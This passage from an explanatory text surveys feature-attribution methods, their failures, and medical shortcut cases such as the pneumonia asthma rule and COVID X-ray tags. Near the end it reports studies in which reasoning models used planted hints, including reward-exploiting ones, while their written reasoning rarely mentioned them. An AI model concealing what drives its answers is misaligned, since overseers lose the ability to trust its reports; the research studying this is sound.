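4. Fit a linear formula g, with at most K parts, that predicts the model's outputs.

For an original input x and variants z, the fit minimises

the sum over z of exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the model, D is the distance between two inputs and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

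Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came mostly from the headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Relying on these words was a shortcut like the hospital code, and accuracy on held-out posts could not reveal it because those posts had the same headers.

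LIME's explanations depend on the input parts and distance measure that developers choose. If a model identifies old photographs by their sepia tint, removing patches won't reveal this, because every remaining patch is still sepia. A linear formula can also fit badly if the model's behaviour is complicated even near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. In 2016, running 5,000 variants through a model of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one decision of a large image network took about ten minutes.

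### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. For attribution, the features are the players. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages over every possible order. For the 78-year-old, there are two orders:

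| Order | Oxygen adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, then age | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Age, then oxygen | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The scores of 0.40 and 0.20 add up to 0.60, the full rise from 0.20 to 0.80. The method divides the extra 0.20 from the combination equally between the two features instead of counting it twice.

With M features, if v(S) is the output when only the features in a set S are known, the score of feature i is

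φᵢ = the sum, over all sets S without i, of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the best-known software for estimating these values. They show that LIME and several other methods share one form, in which the explanation is a sum of feature scores. Within that form, Shapley values are the only scores with three properties:

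- The scores account for the whole output.
- A missing feature scores zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, its score doesn't fall.

An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features. This means more than a million subsets for 20 features. Kernel SHAP therefore runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear formula, as LIME does, but weights a subset of s features by

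(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights, fitting all the subsets gives exact Shapley values. With ten features, a subset of one gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five, because features reveal most about their separate effects when they are almost alone or almost all present.

Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness, but they can disagree. Suppose a model outputs the lower of two numbers, the baseline is 0 for both, and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is always the lower one on the straight path from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that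 preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

### What replaces a missing feature

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the attribution software has to substitute a value for it. When features are correlated, the choice of substitute can completely change the attribution.

Return to the 72-year-old man at Hospital 3, whose saturation was 83%. Suppose the model uses only the hospital code, outputting a 0.9 chance of intensive care for Hospital 3 and 0.1 for the others. Half of all patients are at Hospital 3, so the average output is 0.5. Among patients with low oxygen, 90% are at Hospital 3. His Shapley values then depend on where the replacement values come from:

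| Source of replacement values | Hospital code | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Random patients | 0.40 | 0 |
| Patients who match him on the known features | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| One patient from another hospital | 0.80 | 0 |
| One patient from Hospital 3 | 0 | 0 |

Oxygen gets 0.16 in the second row even though the model ignores it. If we know only that the patient's oxygen is low, he is probably at Hospital 3, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This reflects a real pattern among the patients, but it would mislead a doctor checking the model for shortcuts, because the model would seem to give considerable weight to a sensible medical measurement.

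Drawing replacements from random patients avoids this problem, but it can combine one patient's age with another's oxygen saturation and produce someone unlike anyone in the records, such as a 31-year-old with a saturation of 84%. The model's output for such a patient may be arbitrary, yet it affects the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same concern about the unusual combinations that Shapley values require.

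Sarpong and Commey note that taking replacement values from random patients gives the same result as taking them from matching patients only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using matching patients, but then assume independence to simplify the calculation, which amounts to using random patients. Anyone reporting SHAP values should therefore state which version the software used. Random patients are better for finding shortcuts, because a feature that the model ignores then always scores zero.

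### Features that guarantee the decision

A formal explanation replaces scores with a logical guarantee. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define it as a set of features whose actual values are enough to ensure the decision, whatever values the other features take. The set must also be irreducible, meaning that leaving out any of its features would break the guarantee. For a decision κ(v) on an input v, a sufficient set X satisfies

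for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

If the triage model sends everyone under 40 home, the explanation for the 31-year-old woman is her age alone. A doctor would see from this that the model would have sent her home whatever her oxygen level. For the man at Hospital 3, the explanation is the hospital code. A related kind of explanation, called contrastive, is an irreducible set of features that could change the decision if they took other values.

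To find a sufficient set, a program can start with all the features and release them one at a time, keeping a feature only if the guarantee fails without it. This takes one check per feature, but each check covers every possible combination of values for the released features. Twenty released yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations. Programs use automated reasoning tools to avoid testing each one, and fast algorithms exist for some simple kinds of model. Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that the amount of computation this reasoning requires is a drawback. The guarantee also covers impossible inputs, so a set may include a feature only because the guarantee would otherwise fail for a combination of values that no patient could have.

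One criticism of Shapley values is that they can give an irrelevant feature a larger score than a relevant one. In formal explanations, a feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient set. For example, suppose a decision tree with four yes-or-no features outputs 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0. Features 2, 3 and 4 together guarantee this output whatever the value of feature 1, which is the only irrelevant feature. Yet feature 1 has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while the others have −0.12 each.

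This happens because Shapley values also include a feature's effect when other features are unknown. The average output over all 16 possible inputs is 3/16. Learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles the average to 3/8, so feature 1 gets credit even though it makes no difference once the other three values are known.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, Shapley values ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for at least one input. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen with any number of features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that relevant features can also score exactly zero.

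Marques-Silva and Huang's conclusion that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed for explaining models goes too far. The 61.7% counts a function if the problem occurs for any of its 16 inputs, but the problem affected only about 10% of all combinations of function and input. Trained models are also not a random sample of possible functions. More importantly, Shapley values and formal explanations have different uses. A Shapley value is not a reliable guide to whether changing one feature alone could have changed a decision. It is better suited to dividing a change in the output among the features that produced it together.

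### Passages of text as features

A language model's prompt can contain thousands of tokens, and few people want a separate score for each. Developers can instead treat words, sentences or whole documents as the features. They also need to define the output, because a reply consists of many tokens. They usually keep the original reply fixed and measure the probability the model assigns to it after they remove part of the prompt.

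ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applies LIME's approach to the documents a model has been given:

1. Split the documents into sentences, and delete a random selection of them.
2. Compute the probability p of the original statement with the remaining sentences.
3. Repeat this, then fit a linear formula that predicts log(p/(1 − p)) from which sentences were present.

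The fit favours formulas that give most sentences a weight of zero. This greatly reduces the number of runs needed, because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence separately would have taken 98. ContextCite also ranked the prompt injection as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

These attributions identify the text that caused a statement, whereas the citations that many chatbots provide point to text that could support it. Suppose the notes say "no history of asthma" and the triage model writes that the patient has asthma. A search for supporting evidence finds nothing, but ContextCite can still point to the sentence that the model misread. A model can also correctly cite a source for something it would have written without that source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) draws the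 same distinction between supporting a claim and causing it.

That last case also affects attribution. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested ContextCite and three other methods before and after training models on some of the relevant information. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the overlap between the rankings before and after training was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. A passage that contains the right answer can score near zero because the model already knows the answer. Trinh and colleagues consider this score unfaithful, but it is correct if it is meant to measure whether deleting the passage would change the reply. A user who wants to check the reply needs a method that searches for supporting evidence instead.

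A linear formula also can't represent the effect of sentences that matter only in combination, such as "she is allergic to penicillin" and "the ward gives penicillin first". Earlier methods could score such interactions for only about 20 features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extended this to about 1,000 by using the fact that few of the possible combinations usually matter. On long inputs, its method predicted a model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score features separately.

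### Cheaper attribution for long prompts

ContextCite needs new runs of the model for every statement it explains. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces its successor, AT2, which does most of its computation in advance. Language models contain many attention heads, components that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Averaging their weights gives unreliable attributions because some heads are much more informative than others. AT2 instead learns a coefficient for each head by deleting text from a set of training examples. To explain a new reply, it combines the attention weights using these coefficients, with no further deletions. Its attributions were about as accurate as those of methods that use many deletions for every example.

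Deleting each token separately remains the most direct approach, but a prompt of 100,000 tokens would need 100,000 runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show how to estimate all these effects with a number of evaluations that doesn't depend on the prompt's length. Their method lets tokens be partly hidden, changes many of them at once in random directions, and uses gradients to separate their effects. It then tests individually the few tokens whose estimates are least certain. For an error of ε, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to

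√(log(1/ε)) / ε

so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number. They prove that no method can do substantially better with the same kind of access to the model. Each evaluation costs more than an ordinary run, however, and the guarantee requires effects that depend on many tokens at once to shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues tested it on a small retrieval task with a model of only a billion weights.

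*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needs only two forward runs and one backward pass. One run uses the original prompt and the other masks all the tokens of interest. The backward pass replaces each gradient with the average slope between the two runs. For the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the slope between x = 0 and x = 2 is 0.5, so x again gets the full credit of 1. A token's score is positive if the token supports the reply and negative if it opposes it. The scores add up to the change in the reply's log-probability between the two runs. The method divides this total according to its rules for each operation in the network. For example, when the network multiplies two quantities that both change, the method splits their joint effect equally between them.

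On a model with 8 billion weights, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds to process 16 examples and used 18.8 GB of memory, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 GB for FlashTrace, another 2026 method. On tasks that required following a variable through a text, DeltaTrace's highest-scoring tokens included 88% of the relevant ones, compared with 77% for FlashTrace. On HotpotQA, DeltaTrace found all the supporting facts for 85% of questions, slightly behind an older method at 88%. Finding the evidence that people marked doesn't prove that the model used it, a problem the next section discusses.

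Written reasoning complicates attribution. Suppose a model reads a patient's oxygen saturation of 84%, writes "her oxygen is dangerously low" and then recommends intensive care. If a developer deletes the reading but keeps the reasoning, the recommendation barely changes, so the reading scores close to zero. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, estimates how much each token contributes to every later one and follows these links through the reasoning. DeltaTrace can instead treat the reasoning and the answer as a single output, so the reading's score includes how much it raised the probability of the sentence about low oxygen.

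Gradients are still useful when developers want to choose which output to explain. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compute gradients for one possible next token, for all the next-token probabilities together, or for the model's uncertainty. The last two versions significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 tests that removed tokens.

### Following the steps inside the model

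All these methods link inputs to an output without showing what happens between them. An attribution graph, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2025, traces input tokens through internal features, which are patterns of activity inside the network. For the triage model, a graph might link the token "84" to an internal feature for low oxygen, then to one for respiratory failure, and then to the output "intensive care".

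*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how to build an attribution graph. Researchers first replace some of the network's layers with transcoders, which imitate those layers using a small number of active internal features. They then run a prompt and freeze the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts at the values they took. The remaining calculation is linear, so the input to each internal feature is exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier ones. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph does not show why the model attended to one token rather than another. The graph also describes the substitute network, which may not match the original.

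Software such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) helps researchers train transcoders and build graphs, but interpreting a graph has usually required experts to examine its internal features and group them by meaning. *ADAG* (2026) automates the whole process. It can use the network's own neurons instead of transcoders, keeps the neurons whose contribution exceeds a threshold, groups them, and describes each group. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also uses language models to group and label features. Its evaluation covers only 15 reference graphs from one model, and its grouping ignores where features occur in the prompt and how they influence each other.

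## Testing whether attributions show what a model relies on

An attribution method returns scores whether or not they describe the model correctly. The best reason to look for the features a model relies on is that people who looked have found dangerous ones, though not always by attribution.

### Hazards that came to light

In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the neural networks were never used on patients because a less accurate system, which learned readable rules, had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk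 of dying from pneumonia.

Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Sending them home based on the model's low risk estimate would have denied them that treatment. Tests on held-out patients could not reveal the problem, because those with asthma had received the same care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it. But they had no way to find other patterns of the same kind. Such a pattern could exist for pregnant women, for example, who might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers therefore rejected the networks and chose logistic regression.

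Caruana and colleagues later returned to 14,199 of these patients with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a small table for each of a few pairs:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p) + the sum of f_ij(x_i, x_j) over the chosen pairs

Anyone can plot and read the curves, and the asthma effect appeared in them again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care.

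Attribution did reveal that a well-known image classifier relied on source tags in the photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. The comparison used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through a model and divides it among the pixels. The highest scores fell on the horse and rider for a neural network, but on the lower left corner for an older type of classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in that corner naming their source. Researchers call this kind of failure the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to its questioners' facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious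 Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the finding by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" output but barely affected the neural network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of model that several research groups had published for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays that others had gathered from journal figures and websites, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the disease perfectly. The first warning came from testing the models on X-rays from hospitals in Spain, where they lost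 half their predictive performance.

That result showed that there was a problem but did not identify the cause. Attribution maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the edges of the picture, the shoulders and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect.

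Testing on outside data can also fail to reveal shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back, just as well at new hospitals. A model that used either as a clue to COVID-19 might stay accurate there without detecting the disease.

In 2026, researchers swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no" and found that Jev relied on the names of its options, as described earlier. This test required neither attribution nor outside data.

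### Whether the scores depend on the model

The successes above do not show how often attribution methods are wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that a saliency map, an attribution drawn over an image to show which pixels are important, should at minimum change when the model does. They replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. Random weights contain no learned information about birds, so the map for a picture of a bird should differ from the trained network's map.

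Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in the network's last convolutional layer, both passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients backwards, failed. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that outlines objects.

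With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores changed almost at once, but the outline of the bird remained visible because each score depends partly on the pixel's own value. Someone judging by eye could easily accept a map from a network that no longer works.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

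*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task affected these results. It uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, and finds that guided backpropagation then passes too. The paper still accepts that a map should change when the model does. But a map that passes this test can still be wrong about both versions of the model.

Tests of accuracy have been discouraging too. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark in which many popular methods identified important features no better than chance, and a study of chest X-rays in which seven methods did significantly worse than radiologists. The comparison with radiologists is harder to interpret, because if a network relies on a letter in the corner of the X-ray, a correct attribution map should differ from a radiologist's.

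### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Lapuschkin and colleagues could recognise the source tag as a shortcut once they saw it highlighted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when users do not know what to look for. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images from other classes. They counted the model as relying on the signal if it switched its prediction to the chosen class for more than 85% of these images, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10%.

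They then compared each method's maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The table gives the similarity on images containing the tag, for models that estimate bone age from hand X-rays and models that recognise dog breeds. A similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical, and two unrelated images score close to 0.

| Method | Bone age, relies on tag | Bone age, ignores tag | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
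|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image. All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For the dog pictures, the plain gradient map matched the tag more closely for the normal model than for the model with the shortcut. The blurred background was hard to reveal with any of the methods, even when the researchers knew about it.

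Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without a warning about possible shortcuts, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only the group using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures the effect of a named concept, such as stripes, so someone has to think of the concept first.

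*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds in its title that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found one such shortcut by grouping the maps for thousands of images by similarity. One unusual group showed that their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. People had looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. Grouping maps automatically is therefore a better way to find unsuspected shortcuts than showing people a few examples, but it still needs images that contain the shortcut and a person who recognises the pattern as a fault.

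### Disagreement between methods and between models

Developers often run several methods on the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Most of them cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. One measure that Krishna and colleagues derived from the interviews is

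feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

so two top-five lists with three features in common have an agreement of 0.6. They compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. Sarpong and Commey put the median rank correlation in that study below 0.5. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or gave no way to settle the conflict.

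Disagreement between attribution methods is a useful warning, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because methods can agree and all be wrong (*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, 2026).

The same attribution method can also produce different scores for models that give the same answers. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between such models on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP scores was below 0.5. Disagreement was much more common between a linear model and one built from decision trees than between two tree models. The models only had to give the same yes-or-no answers, so their underlying probabilities could still differ.

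Two models that make the same predictions can have different attribution scores, and both sets of scores can be correct. For example, if one triage model used the hospital code and another used blood oxygen, accurate attributions for the two would differ even if both sent the same recorded patients to intensive care.

Correlated features make such differences unavoidable. Suppose the hospitals record blood oxygen with both a finger sensor and an ear sensor, and the readings are nearly identical. One training run may produce a model that relies on the finger reading, and the next a model that relies on the ear reading. The correct ranking of the two readings is then different for each model, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, using the proof checker Lean, that when features are correlated, no method can rank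 every feature, describe each model correctly and stay stable across equally good models.

The simplest fix is to give the two blood oxygen sensors one shared score instead of ranking them separately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit on scores for single features and shows that scores for groups of features can avoid it.

### Why scores can fail to predict the model's behaviour

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method that satisfies both completeness and linearity can do this reliably. These methods include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

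The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The family of possible models must be flexible enough to behave in any chosen way inside that range and differently outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this second condition.

To see why the scores fail, suppose a triage model uses only blood oxygen. A patient with a saturation of 91% has a predicted 0.5 chance of needing intensive care, and the average prediction over all patients is 0.2. With one feature, completeness leaves no choice, and oxygen must score the whole difference of 0.3. But two very different models fit this description:

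- The first outputs 0.5 for every saturation from 89% to 93%.
- The second falls steadily from 0.7 at 89% to 0.3 at 93%.

Both models can have an average output of 0.2, because their outputs for other patients can differ. A small change in the patient's oxygen changes only the second model's output, yet the score is the same for both models. Linearity extends the example to models with many inputs, since such a model may depend only on oxygen.

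Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on any test that uses only the scores. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting that the output depends on a feature, and specificity the chance of correctly finding that it does not, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves 50% on both, which is already on this limit.

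The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the methods could predict if small changes in a feature would affect the output, and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. However, the image tests treated each pixel as a feature, and few users want to know what happens when one pixel changes.

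Scores can still help find shortcuts. If the replacement values come from random patients, a non-zero score for the hospital code proves that the model uses it, but the model may also use the code when its score is zero. Suppose the three hospitals are equally large and the model outputs 0.1 for patients at Hospital 1, 0.5 at Hospital 2 and 0.9 at Hospital 3, whatever their condition. The average output is 0.5, so the code scores zero for a patient at Hospital 2, even though changing it to Hospital 3 would raise the output to 0.9.

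### Changing the feature and running the model again

The theorem applies to users who see only the scores. Someone who can run the model can test directly whether it relies on a feature by changing the feature and observing the output. For the hospital code, two extra runs per patient cover every possible value. The developers could do this for all 10,000 records and count how many decisions change.

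A continuous feature has too many values to try them all. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, n random trials within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm about a feature that has no effect. With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and changes of up to 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The cost rises steeply when features have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%.

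These tests also have weaknesses. Someone has to choose what to change, and an edited input may be unlike anything the model will receive in use. The random patches in the X-ray study partly addressed this problem by showing how much the model reacted to editing in general. The most convincing cases used attribution to suggest a feature, then edited the input to test whether the model relied on it.

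Direct tests also matter because people can manipulate explanations. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers have shown an adversary can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the predictions. An auditor should therefore ask for access to the model rather than rely on maps its developer supplies.

### Whether written reasoning names what changed the answer

A language model's written reasoning looks like an explanation, and researchers can test it in the same way, by changing the prompt. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions. Across the experiments, such biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments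 for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the bias.

Those models were built before developers trained language models to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two models with such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They inserted a hint into each question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. In a separate experiment, they trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers and included hints pointing to them. The models learned to use the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2%.

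The evaluation organisation METR replied in August 2025 that these hints were too easy, because a model can follow a professor's opinion without reasoning about it. When METR used hints that took several steps to work out, the reasoning almost always revealed them. Written reasoning may therefore be good evidence of what influenced a model only when the influence is complicated.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Some models answered "yes" to both and justified each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but well below 1% for several stronger models.

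In triage, the simple influences may be the dangerous ones. A note that "the family doctor thinks she can go home" could change a model's recommendation while its written reasoning mentions only the patient's age. Hospitals can check whether the note changed the recommendation by deleting it and running the model again. All these figures come from models that have since been superseded, so hospitals need to repeat the test on the model they use.

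### Models that are transparent by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She reasons that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor cannot tell which patients those are. An attribution map also shows which parts of an input a network used but not how it used them. A transparent model avoids these problems because its explanation is the calculation that produced the answer.

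The usual objection to transparent models is that they are less accurate, and an inaccurate model also harms patients. The 1990s project gave up a large lead in accuracy, 0.86 to 0.77, when it rejected its neural networks. Rudin replies that careful work usually closes the gap when the features are meaningful measurements. Later results from Caruana and colleagues support this. On the 14,199 patients, their additive model had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees. On the much larger task of predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it matched the best opaque model at 0.78.

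This approach is harder to apply to images and text. A separate curve for each pixel would be useless, because the same pixel shows a lung in one X-ray and a shoulder in another. Simple models can still learn shortcuts. Logistic regression also learned that asthma was protective, and DeGrave and colleagues found that simpler image models lost as much performance at new hospitals as complex ones. Shortcuts are easier to find in a transparent model, but someone still has to read it. A doctor could check the pneumonia model's 56 curves and tables in an afternoon, but a model of the readmission data, which had thousands of attributes, would take much longer.

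Rudin's case is very strong for a triage model with three features, since the hospitals would lose little or no accuracy. They would probably have to rely on direct tests for a model that reads X-rays or clinical notes.

### Removing a shortcut

An additive model is the easiest to repair. Caruana and colleagues could set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Setting it to zero stops the model from lowering the predicted risk for asthmatics, but still understates the danger, because asthmatics are at higher risk than others if they do not receive intensive care. Most asthmatics in the records did receive it, so a doctor has to estimate how much higher the risk is without it.

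With a neural network, developers have to change the data and retrain. They can delete the feature, but the network may infer it from others. The pneumonia records also include wheezing, from which a network could partly infer asthma. If the triage hospitals delete the hospital code, they should check whether other inputs, such as the style of the notes, still reveal the hospital. They should also expect accuracy on the old records to fall, because the code did predict the answer in those records.

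*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that more data may not help if it has the same flaw. Less biased and better annotated data can help. Some standard corrections also fail in the worst cases. One trains a network to ignore everything that distinguishes one data source from another. In the COVID-19 collection, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from the other, so this correction would also have trained the network to ignore the signs of the disease.

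DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing images in the same way for all patients. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* offers a way to check the result, by testing whether networks that respond only to a particular property, such as sharpness or contrast, can separate positive from negative images. The networks could separate them in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. One of those three was the source of the Spanish positive images. DeGrave and colleagues had combined these images with negatives from elsewhere and found other shortcuts. A dataset can therefore pass a test for sharpness and contrast and still lead a model to rely on the shoulder region of the image.

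If some training cases break the pattern, developers can give them more weight. In Waterbirds, a common benchmark, a model classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and 95% of each type appear over the matching background, water or land. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.3%, but 72.6% on the worst combination of bird and background. A method that uses background labels to concentrate on the worst group raised that group's accuracy to 91.4% and lowered the average to 93.5%. The paper's own method doesn't need those labels for the training images. It trains a model once, gives more weight to the images that model got wrong, and trains again. This raised accuracy on the worst group to 86.7%.

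Reweighting could not have helped the pneumonia project much, because few asthmatics went without intensive care. It could help the triage hospitals more, because one in ten of Hospital 3's recorded patients did not need intensive care. Giving those patients more weight would make the model rely more on blood oxygen. The hospitals could then change the code and run the model again to see whether the code still affected the output.

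## Tracing uncertainty to particular input features

Uncertainty attribution aims to explain why a model is unsure by giving each input feature a score for its contribution to the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model recommends sending a patient home, with 70% confidence. The doctor can't tell from this whether to repeat a measurement, order another test or ignore the model. If the doctor also knew that the model was unsure because no young patient in the training data had such low oxygen, they could check the sensor and then examine the patient.

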